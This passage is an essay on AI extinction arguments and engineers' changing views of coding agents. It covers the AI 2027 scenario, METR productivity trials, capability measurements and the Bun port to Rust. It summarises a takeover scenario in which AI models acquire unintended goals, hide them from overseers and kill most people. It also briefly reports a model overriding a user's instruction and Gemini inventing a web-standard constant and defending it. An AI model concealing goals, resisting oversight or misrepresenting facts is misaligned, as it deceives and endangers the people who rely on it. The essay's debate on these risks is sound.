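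1. Two countries build nuclear weapons and put them on ballistic missiles. Both technologies are known to work.
2. A political crisis gets out of hand, as one did in 1914.
3. The weapons flatten cities and kill tens of millions of people, as the Second World War did.

The skeptic argued that experts could confidently calculate the result of a nuclear war, but no expert had explained specifically how AI would cause extinction. A lone genius might use AI to make something horrible in a garage, but everyone else would have AI too. If someone released an engineered plague, other people's systems would quickly design a vaccine, and local clinics would print it. The skeptic said governments should leave researchers alone until somebody could point to a solid mechanism.

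The demand for a mechanism is a stronger objection than the claim that language models only predict text, because it doesn't depend on how today's models work. Someone could expect machines to become far more capable than humans and still ask exactly how those machines would kill eight billion people.

The claim that nobody had proposed a route was too strong even in 2023. In his TIME article that March, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, and suggested that an AI confined to the internet could use these laboratories to build artificial life. Skeptics could fairly reply that nobody had shown an AI doing this, and that they were asking for a route made of proven steps.

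By that standard, nuclear war is not a proven route to extinction either. The three steps end with tens of millions dead. Killing everyone would require something more, such as smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years, and nobody has observed that happening after a nuclear war.

Waiting for proven steps can also mean waiting too long. In early 1939, physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy, but nobody had built a bomb. A government that demanded working technology would have dismissed the danger until the first test in July 1945. The skeptic's best answer is that the physicists of 1939 had measurements and equations they could use to estimate the energy of a chain reaction. Nobody has an equation that predicts what an AI of a given ability will try to do. The lack of one seriously weakens the case for worry, but also makes it hard to show that such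 an AI would be safe.

The reassurance about vaccines does not meet the skeptic's own standard. Clinics that can print a new vaccine on demand are no more proven than an AI that can design a plague, and the commenter admitted the examples were fictional. The reassurance also assumes the defenders can trust their AI. If the worry is that nobody can reliably control the goals of these systems, adding a second system does not obviously help.

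### Predicting the winner without the moves

The main reply to the skeptic was a version of the chess argument about Garry Kasparov in which Magnus Carlsen, the world's strongest player, starts a pawn down. Carlsen will probably still win, even though you can't say how.

The rating system used in chess makes the point exact. It gives every player a number based on past results, and predicts a player's average score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

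expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

If a player rated 2,800 plays one rated 1,600, the exponent is −3 and the stronger player's expected score is about 0.999. The formula doesn't include openings or tactics. So the absence of a detailed plan doesn't show that a much stronger opponent would fail to find one.

But ratings come from thousands of games under fixed rules, and people have never competed with a superhuman AI for control of the world. A large enough handicap can also outweigh skill. Carlsen would lose to a competent amateur if he started with only a king and a few pawns, and people start with all the power stations, factories and weapons. Anyone who uses the comparison has to explain separately why an AI could overcome such a disadvantage.

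The user who mentioned Carlsen did offer some specifics. The AI would work mainly by talking to people and persuading them to do things that mostly seemed harmless or sensible. Training might not give it goals that lasted in new situations, just as evolution selected people for having children and people invented contraception. The user also argued that humans had taken over almost the whole living world by being cleverer than other animals, which now lived or died as humans chose. But the same user said that doomers were not normally worried about any language model then in development, so this user and the skeptic hardly disagreed about the AI of 2023.

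Supplying a mechanism has a cost, because every detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

A skeptic can therefore reject a general warning for lacking a mechanism and a detailed one for being far-fetched. Both complaints can be fair, but disaster may be more likely than any one route to it, since there may be many routes.

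### AI 2027

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, the most widely read attempt to supply the missing detail. It is a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company. In outline:

1. The company's AI becomes good enough at programming to replace its programmers.
2. It speeds up research on better AI, and each model helps to build the next until people can contribute almost nothing.
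3. Training gives the later models goals that nobody intended, and they hide this.
4. Employees find warning signs, but the company continues because a Chinese rival is close behind.
5. Governments and businesses come to rely on the AI, which directs a rapid expansion of factories and robots.
6. Once it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases.

The story also has an ending in which the company slows down after the warning signs, builds models it can control, and people survive.

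Kokotajlo and his colleagues thus gave the nuclear skeptic a specific sequence to examine. One objection to Bostrom's argument was that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. They dealt with this by having the AI wait until robots could do that work. According to the summary Manuel shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the story rests on extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier successful forecasts. These are better grounds for the early steps than for the late ones, because there is a trend in programming ability to extrapolate but none in machines taking over countries.

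Hacker News users argued about those earlier forecasts. In 2021, Kokotajlo had written a blog post about what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, jokes that he got everything right, and then lists exceptions, including US restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 rather than 2024, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. One user was astonished by how much Kokotajlo had foreseen. Another thought the post looked good only because most of its claims were safe, such as that language models would get bigger and better. They pointed out that Kokotajlo had expected training a model to take a year, when it took weeks. They also said that writers on extinction often mix easy predictions with heavy hedging so that readers remember them as right.

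That is a reasonable warning about how to score forecasts. A prediction deserves credit only if informed people at the time would have doubted it, and some that look obvious now were less obvious before ChatGPT. But even a perfect record of predictions about chatbots would be weak evidence of whether a superhuman AI would turn on people.

Other commenters disputed the dates. One agreed that such an outcome was possible but could not see it happening within two or three years. Many doubted even the first step, because the AI coding tools they used at work still disappointed them. Another thought the people controlling AI were more likely to be the danger. Less politely, one user compared the arrival of the singularity to the return of Jesus, and another wondered who was paying the writers. Someone replied that the website had a prominent page about who they were.

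One commenter who was skeptical of the timetable called controlling a superintelligent machine a "pipe dream", but thought people might survive, since people are smarter than dogs and keep them around. This commenter doubted extinction but still expected humanity to lose control of its future permanently if anyone built such a machine, which is itself an existential catastrophe. They saw no point in trying to prevent it, because they believed countries never manage to cooperate. Someone replied that countries had cooperated on human cloning, biological weapons and the neutrality of Antarctica.

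The title of *AI 2027* made it easy to read the year as a deadline, though the co-author's introduction was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicted a backlash if the year passed without a catastrophe, and stressed that nobody associated with the scenario was even 95 percent sure that AI would transform the world within twenty years. A missed date would be evidence against the predicted speed but would not refute the proposed mechanism. Skeptics can object that a prediction is hard to refute if its date can be moved.

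The predicted order of events is easier to check than the predicted date. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicts that AI will frighten people with hacking before biological weapons, partly because it was already improving so quickly at coding. An engineer who finds the scenario's ending absurd can still watch whether AI takes over programming work, whether that speeds up AI research, and whether the resulting systems do what their makers intended.

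## Disappointing tools and the claim of a plateau, 2024 to autumn 2025

By 2024 many engineers were using language models at work. For *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 software practitioners between April and August of that year, and almost all had made AI tools part of their daily routine. Most liked the tools but found them limited on complex, unfamiliar or highly specialized work, so they did not fear for their jobs. The researchers recruited through their own networks and accepted only people who had used AI, so the sample is probably more favorable to AI than the profession as a whole.

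Hacker News users described the failures in more detail. One who asked OpenAI's models for code in OCaml, a less common programming language, got syntax errors and functions from the wrong libraries. Another found that Google's Gemini repeatedly failed to produce a starter project that would build. A third said a model kept "correcting" a deliberate shortcut in his code after he told it to stop, though another programmer pointed out that the shortcut might have been a real error.

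In the spring of 2025, the maintainer of jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser, found that Gemini kept adding a constant that is not in the official web standard, with an invented value of 16. When he objected, Gemini produced polite paragraphs about a "combined, effective standard" that supposedly contained it.

### From broken code to a safe world

Some engineers took such failures as evidence about much more than programming. In autumn 2025, a LessWrong user described a private chat group of technically minded friends who dismissed the risks of AI because they dismissed its abilities. They compared it to cryptocurrency, and some tried a model occasionally and remembered the worst of five results for the next year. This is an account by someone who disagreed with them, but the reasoning is familiar from Hacker News. In full, it runs:

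1. This tool fails at programming tasks that I find routine.
2. Ending the world would be far harder than those tasks.
3. A system that fails at easy things will fail at harder ones.
4. So this tool cannot end the world.
5. So AI is not going to end the world.

The fourth step is true of every coding assistant of 2024, and hardly anyone who worried about extinction disputed it. The third is less reliable than it looks, because tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for machines. One Hacker News user with severe hearing loss used a speech model to subtitle a 1980s television series, while coding agents of the same period could get stuck putting filenames in alphabetical order. But a takeover would require carrying out a long plan without ruining it, and the coding failures were good evidence that the models couldn't do that.

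It can improve quickly, though. Suppose a model completes each step of a task with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the whole task. The number of steps n at which it has an even chance of success is:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

A model that fails at one step in 100 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that fails at one step in 1,000 has an even chance of completing about 690. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer. A user in the Hacker News thread on GPT-5 argued that each such improvement is exponentially harder than the last. That may be true, but a tool can still go from useless to useful on a long job without a change that users would notice on a short one.

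The fifth step depends on why the tool fails. An engineer who has found a permanent cause can predict that later systems will fail too. Another user in the GPT-5 thread thought that language models make things up by nature and would continue to do so until someone found a new design. The jsdom maintainer thought better models and better software around them could fix most of what had annoyed him. A list of failures can't show which view is right, because it would look the same in either case.

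Some commenters thought the danger came from the tools' incompetence. In August 2025, godelski, a Hacker News user who works on the design of AI models, put the chance of doom quite low but still took safety seriously. The user thought that people were handing decisions to machines that lacked real intelligence, and that a machine with general intelligence would be less of a problem because it would understand that nobody wants to die for paper clips. The earlier example of the deleted backups shows why that last claim is doubtful. godelski also accused doomers of making things worse by encouraging countries to race. Someone replied that the fear of doom was probably the only argument for slowing the race.

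### Ptacek's essay

Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the cloud company Fly.io and a veteran Hacker News commenter, wrote the best-known attack on engineers' contempt for AI tools. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Ptacek (2025) complained that some of the smartest people he knew thought AI was a fad like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose prices had collapsed. He wrote that even if all progress stopped that day, language models would still be the second most important development of his career. He thought talented people were doing work by hand "out of spite" when the models already did it better.

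He limited his argument to software development and defended the tools as they stood in June 2025. He reminded readers that programmers had always been responsible for the code they add to a project, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The essay had 2,229 points on Hacker News after about a day and 2,356 at a later count, according to Plushcap's *Content Deep Dive*. One of the first commenters claimed that language models had turned him from a "3-4x programmer" into a "9-15x" one. Other users ridiculed him. One said he was now a 500x programmer who had a second agent to review the first one's code, and another added a third agent to check the second. Ptacek asked why anyone would do this instead of just reading the code.

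A more serious critic had tried GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, a few months before and rated it about as useful as a good autocomplete. The self-described 15x programmer replied that Copilot was a bad yardstick, and that he had spent $600 in a month on a better model and thought it worth two or three times that. In many arguments on the site, each side judged AI by a different product. The blogger Ludicity wrote in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* that he had tried hard not to be "the guy that hates AI", but that people he respected kept passing Ptacek's essay around.

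### The METR trial

Nobody in that thread could check whether anyone had become 15 times faster. The next month, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomized trial of AI's effect on programmers' speed, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large, well-known open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

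Each programmer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, sent the finished code for the project's usual review, and reported the total time each task took.

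Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can inflate without getting more done. METR avoided this by having the programmers define the tasks before the coin flip. It then estimated:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they took 19 percent longer. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

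| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers' forecasts of how long particular tasks would take correlated fairly well with the real times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell a long task from a short one, even though they were wrong about whether AI was helping.

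The screen recordings help explain the delay. When using AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the AI's code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the programmers' deep knowledge of them, and unwritten conventions the AI did not follow.

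The jsdom maintainer was one of the 16. He had expected one performance problem to take 30 minutes, but with AI it took more than four hours. He said this could have been bad luck, since he had overestimated some other tasks and underestimated others. On repetitive work, he enjoyed the game of getting the agent to do everything, but he did not think it was faster. That enjoyment may partly explain why programmers believed they were saving time.

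### What engineers made of it

Simon Willison suggested on Hacker News that the tools take much longer to learn than people expect. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and three quarters of them were slower with AI. The only one who had reported more than 50 hours with it beforehand was 38 percent faster, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*

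Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied to Willison in the thread. He wrote that earlier studies had found large gains among people with no more experience than the trial's participants, over 90 percent of whom had already used language models. He added that real experts are difficult to test because people who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful only because their unaided work had declined.

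The evidence about experience later weakened further. According to *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026), a second participant told METR that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours, longer than he had first reported, and AI had slowed him down. Including him lowers the average gain among experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether practice helps.

Another user thought that anyone who used the tools would find their usefulness "pretty irrefutable". The trial is a good reason to distrust that impression. But it doesn't show that the tools were useless, and Becker and colleagues warned against that conclusion. Their results were consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, where several commenters said AI helped them most. The estimated increase in task time was also quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2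 to 39 percent.

The trial provides little evidence about extinction for either side. It shows that one generation of models was less useful on large projects than its test scores suggested, which supports engineers who distrusted the scores. It also shows that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and misjudge its effect by about 40 percentage points, so personal experience is a poor basis for forecasting a technology's future. The people in the trial overrated the tool, so their error does not support the idea that skeptics were underrating the tools available to them.

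### The experiment that programmers would not finish

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR described the data as only very weak evidence of how much AI was helping.

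Too many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take him 20. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two from 20 hours to two. If he submits only the eight, the experiment will show that AI saves no time.

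METR therefore thought the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and programmers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken. In *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blogger corrected posts claiming that the follow-up had found an 18 percent productivity boost, since METR had called the data unreliable.

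In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. When a Hacker News user cited the survey as proof that the 2025 trial was out of date, another objected that the trial had shown why such reports can't be trusted. METR shares this doubt, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Engineers did later change how they worked with coding agents, but their own estimates don't establish how much more they produced.

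### GPT-5 disappoints

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after people had spent more than two years imagining what it might do. *Hacker News Discussion Summary* (primaprashant, 2025) recorded 1,700 points and 1,983 comments on the Hacker News thread after about 15 hours. The share of AI posts with a negative tone was already rising at the time.

Many commenters were unimpressed by GPT-5. One joked that OpenAI had taken "GPT-4.0.0.1" and named it GPT-5. Another wrote that, after years of effort, the new model could not be trusted any more than the original ChatGPT. Others defended it. A developer with early access said it had added code to record what was going wrong and then solved a problem that another company's agent had been stuck on for a week. Another user predicted that nobody would agree to go back to GPT-4 if asked.

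The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and his article drew another long discussion. In comments that Willison saved under his username, simonw (2025), one user thought GPT-5 was mainly a way for OpenAI to cut costs while it tried to reach a billion users, and complained that nobody was discussing the more powerful Pro version. If the user was right, the launch was better evidence of what OpenAI could afford to give everyone than of the best model it could build. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that GPT-5 was not a much larger model, but thought its defenders should ask why OpenAI had not built one.

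People also disagreed about which earlier models were the big advances. In the Hacker News thread *OpenAI Progress* (2025), a user ranked the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the largest because it turned a party trick into something occasionally useful. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5*, thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A casual user might have missed much of that improvement because it came largely on hard problems that few people give a chatbot.

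### The claim of a plateau

Many skeptics saw the launch of GPT-5 as confirmation that the method behind language models could not improve them much further. In *GPT-5 feels like writing on the wall* (2025), a technology worker who said they had no special expertise wrote that the models were reaching the limits of scaling. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, considered the same possibility in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* An academic article in The Conversation (2025) expressed hope that GPT-5 might mark a turn toward systems that people could control with rigorous engineering.

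A plateau would strengthen the weak fifth step of the argument from broken code. If later models were much like those of 2025, an engineer could judge the danger from the tools on his own computer.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as this computing power, C, increases:

error = a ÷ C^k

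Here a and k are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If k is 0.05, close to the value they found, cutting the error by 10 percent takes about eight times as much computing power, and cutting it by another 10 percent takes about eight times as much again. So returns had been diminishing from the beginning, and companies had kept improving their models by spending much more each time, which skeptics were right to say can't continue forever.

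But a model's ability depends on more than its prediction error. By 2025 companies were also improving models through reinforcement learning and by letting them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Those methods might also stop producing improvements, but a single disappointing launch could not show that they had. Finding out requires following the measurements over the next year.

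### What the measurements found

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

The "horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

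At the launch of GPT-5, METR put its horizon at about two and a quarter hours. A Hacker News user pointed out that forecasters on two sites had expected about two and three quarters, so the disappointment had some basis. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later figures, including some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), give this series:

| Model | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
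| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5. In March 2026, METR corrected the values for recent models downward by up to 20 percent, far too little to turn this rise into a plateau.

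The other measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the score was 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The yearly gains were:

GPT-4 to GPT-5: (150 − 125.8) ÷ 29 months × 12 ≈ 10 points

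GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra: (167 − 150) ÷ 13 months × 12 ≈ 16 points

By this measure, the best models improved faster in the year after the supposed plateau than they had on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Both measurements have serious weaknesses. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from two and a quarter hours in August to more than three and a half in January only because METR revised its tasks and methods, so the exact figures deserve little trust. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and its series can't show what happened through the summer of 2026. A horizon is also the task length at which a model still fails half the time. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of one hour or less.

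Epoch's points don't correspond to any fixed real-world quantity, and a company can raise its score by training on problems that resemble the tests. Neither measurement accounts for cost, so neither can refute the narrower claim that each improvement is getting more expensive.

METR's own trial gives the best reason not to read the scores too literally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, yet experienced programmers who mostly used it or its predecessor became slower on tasks that averaged two hours. When Becker and colleagues let agents based on the model attempt similar work alone, the agents often got the main function right but left out tests and documentation that the projects required. An engineer in August 2025 had good reason to doubt that high scores would carry over to a million-line project. Progress over the following year disproved the further belief that the models had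 nearly stopped improving.

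## Coding agents since November 2025 and what engineers changed their minds about

Programmers noticed the progress of late 2025 most clearly in coding agents. In November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.2 following soon afterwards. Willison (2026) wrote in early January that the models had crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which many harder programming problems became solvable. Over the following months, several respected engineers said they had changed how they worked, and Hacker News users argued about it at length. These discussions were mostly about programming and only occasionally about whether the technology was dangerous.

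### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model in the kind of loop AutoGPT used in 2023, with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Programmers call the software that runs the loop a harness. Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. Suppose a programmer at an online shop types that orders of ten items should get the bulk discount but don't. The work might go like this:

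1. The harness sends the model the request and a list of commands it can use.
2. The model outputs a command to search the shop's code for "discount". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text.
3. The model asks for the most promising file, which gives the discount only if the quantity is greater than 10.
4. The model writes a short test that orders ten items. The harness runs it and the test fails, which confirms the bug.
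5. The model changes the rule to "10 or more" and runs all the shop's tests. The new test passes, but an old one fails because the invoice page has its own copy of the rule.
6. The model corrects the copy and runs the tests again, and they all pass.
7. The model writes a summary, and the programmer can read the changes before accepting them.

A chatbot without tools would have suggested the change to the first file and left the programmer to discover the invoice problem. An agent can recover from a mistake if something in the loop reveals it. Suppose a model's attempts are right 60 percent of the time, wrong in a way the tests catch 30 percent of the time, and wrong in a way they miss 10 percent of the time. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, and every attempt has the same chances, the share of finished work that is wrong is:

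0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.14

The loop has cut the error rate from 40 percent to 14 percent without any improvement in the model. But the tests can't detect the remaining errors, so a programmer who checks only the test results will think the work is perfect.

When Hacker News users asked how to get good results from agents, Willison (2026) put automated tests at the top of his list. One of his projects had 1,500 tests. Claude Code ran the relevant ones as it worked and the whole set at the end. He also recommended detailed error messages, since whatever a failed test prints goes back to the model.

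### Why longer jobs became possible

In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a talk he gave in May, Willison (2026) credits reinforcement learning for the improvement in coding agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models on tasks that software can check, especially in combination with their own harnesses. Code suits this method because a computer can score it without a human reader. Willison thought the agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work", and he no longer spent most of his time fixing their stupid mistakes. Small gains in reliability add up over the many steps of a long job.

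Long jobs were also limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Every file and test result uses some of it up. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average step adds 5,000, the window is full after 40 steps. In a technique called compaction, the harness then replaces the history with a summary of, say, 10,000 tokens, which leaves room for another 38 steps. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across many windows in this way. Willison noticed that Hacker News users were confused about what was new, because Claude Code already summarized its history when it ran out of room. The summary may leave out something important, such as an instruction from the start of the job.

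Nobody had defined the threshold that programmers felt coding agents had crossed, and their impressions agreed more on the size of the change than on its date or nature. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *November Inflection* (2026), on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, includes the account of a programmer who had written code for almost four decades and last wrote it by hand in late 2025. Lenny's Newsletter summarized an interview with Willison by saying that agents had gone from "mostly works" to "actually works", one step further along than he had described in his own talk.

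### Salvatore Sanfilippo gives up writing code by hand

Salvatore Sanfilippo created Redis, a database that many websites use to fetch data quickly, and has a reputation for small, carefully written programs. In January 2026 he published "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype" on his blog, antirez. He had long expected AI to transform programming, and in 2020 had left his job to write a novel about automation. He had thought the change was at least a few years away, but he no longer believed that. He wrote that for most projects, it no longer made sense to write the code yourself, except for fun.

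He described four jobs that had taken him hours instead of weeks. Claude Code helped him add support for international characters to a library that handles typed commands. It tracked down intermittent, timing-related failures in Redis's tests. In five minutes it wrote a 700-line library that runs a small language model only 15 percent slower than the standard software does. When he gave it the design document for changes he had recently made to Redis himself, it reproduced them in about 20 minutes.

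The last job is the most informative because Sanfilippo had already done the work and could compare the results. It also shows how much he had contributed, since deciding on the design can be harder than writing the code. He acknowledged that success depended on the kind of program and on how well the programmer could describe the problem.

Sanfilippo wrote that he didn't want AI to succeed economically, that he was scared of a few companies controlling it, and that he worried about people who would lose their jobs. He partly disliked his own conclusion, which made him a more persuasive witness than an executive with something to sell. In a short post also titled *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, Willison (2026) was glad that someone had been brave enough to say it.

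The Hacker News thread on Sanfilippo's post had 1,279 points and 1,623 comments when it was four days old, as recorded in frizlab's *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*. Many commenters discussed what makes programming enjoyable. Sanfilippo had told programmers that the fun was in building things and was still there. One user answered that some people enjoy writing the code itself. Another said they could never get absorbed in waiting for a model and then checking what it had written. A third had coworkers who used to feel that way but had started saying in the previous two months that they had never had so much fun in their careers.

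One user quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who remembered early programmers scorning a tool that let them use symbols instead of numerical addresses, even though it saved them time. The comparison suggests that programmers who resist AI are likewise just resisting a convenience. But the older tools translated a precise language by fixed rules. Another user pointed out that a request in English has no single exact meaning, so a responsible programmer has to keep checking what the model produces from it.

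An engineer who worked on life-sustaining medical systems made a related objection. He said such systems take a long time to build because people need that time to understand them, and that more code gives them more to understand.

By July 2026 Sanfilippo thought reading AI-written code line by line had become mostly pointless. He asked on his blog, antirez, how anyone was supposed to review 5,000 lines a day. In his view, programmers should instead control the ideas by choosing the design, asking the agent how each part works, and testing much more. He still read all the AI-written code that went into Redis, out of respect for its users, though he believed the newest models would find more errors in it than he would. His one doubt was about young programmers who still lacked the experience to form a mental picture of a program. He thought they should learn by writing a small database or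 interpreter themselves.

The medical engineer and Sanfilippo agree that somebody has to understand the system, but they disagree about whether that requires reading its code. The answer probably depends on the person's experience. Sanfilippo can judge a design for Redis because he spent years writing Redis by hand.

### A million lines of Rust

Jarred Sumner ran a much larger experiment on Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript outside a web browser. He had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects most such mistakes before the program can run. Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on Bun, bought the project in December 2025, and the following May Sumner began using Claude to translate it into Rust.

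Hacker News users found the unfinished work almost at once. In *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust* (576 points), Sumner called the thread an overreaction to code that didn't work. He thought there was a very high chance he would throw it all away. The compiler was reporting more than 16,000 errors at the time. He merged the Rust version into the main project on 14 May, 11 days after he started.

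Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains the procedure:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other agents looked for errors in their answers.
3. He tried the method on three files.
4. Up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others tried to show that it was wrong. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning.
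5. Further loops fixed the compiler's errors and then the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on every platform.

At the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the port added 1,009,272 lines. If a careful reader gets through 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take:

1,009,272 ÷ 500 ≈ 2,000 hours

That is about a year's work for one person. Sumner monitored the output for most of the 11 days but relied on the tests and the reviewing agents to judge the code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimated that three engineers who knew the project would have needed a year, and said that in practice they would never have done it.

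These figures come from Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model. He wrote that Claude Code had used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. The first claim is easy to check, and Willison found the version number of an unreleased Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code.

Sumner also listed mistakes. The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke, and he says the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks the same in both languages. Zig always runs the instruction inside a particular kind of check, but Rust removes both the check and the instruction from the version that goes to users. A necessary update to a list was inside such a check, so it ran on developers' machines but not on users'. In another case, an agent left in a temporary number that cut the limit on long file names from 8.4 million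 to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

About a day after the merge, a Hacker News thread with 420 points linked to a complaint that the Rust code failed basic checks for undefined behavior, where the language doesn't define what a program will do. The complaint was serious because Sumner had moved to Rust for its guarantees. He reported that by July about 4 percent of the code was in blocks marked "unsafe", which let programmers bypass some of those guarantees, and that these blocks were mainly for working with libraries in other languages.

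Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how anyone could rely on a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version to check a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Sumner would answer that Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors the tests had missed. But neither the compiler nor the tests had caught the update that disappeared. Kelley also thought that several improvements Sumner credited to the port had been available in Zig all along, and that bugs go away when people spend time fixing them.

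Kelley was nonetheless surprised by what the agents had done. He admitted that he hadn't thought the technology was ready for such a stunt, and added, "But he did it." He was not promoting AI, as he remained contemptuous of the code.

Supporters of the port emphasized how much engineering had gone into it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) praised Sumner for describing a procedure rather than the fantasy of typing one request and waiting for a miracle. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a note on Sumner's account, called the work "extremely sophisticated". The port also suited agents unusually well because it had two advantages that most new software lacks: the old program showed what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could be reused unchanged because they were written in a third language.

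### "AI psychosis"

The strongest public resistance came from people who used the tools themselves. In May 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, wrote on Twitter that entire companies were under "heavy AI psychosis" and that rational conversation with them was impossible. He would not name anyone because some were friends he deeply respected. Ludicity's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making* opens with the remark. On 16 May it topped the list of the day's most-upvoted stories on Hacker News, with 1,404 points and 697 comments after 14 hours.

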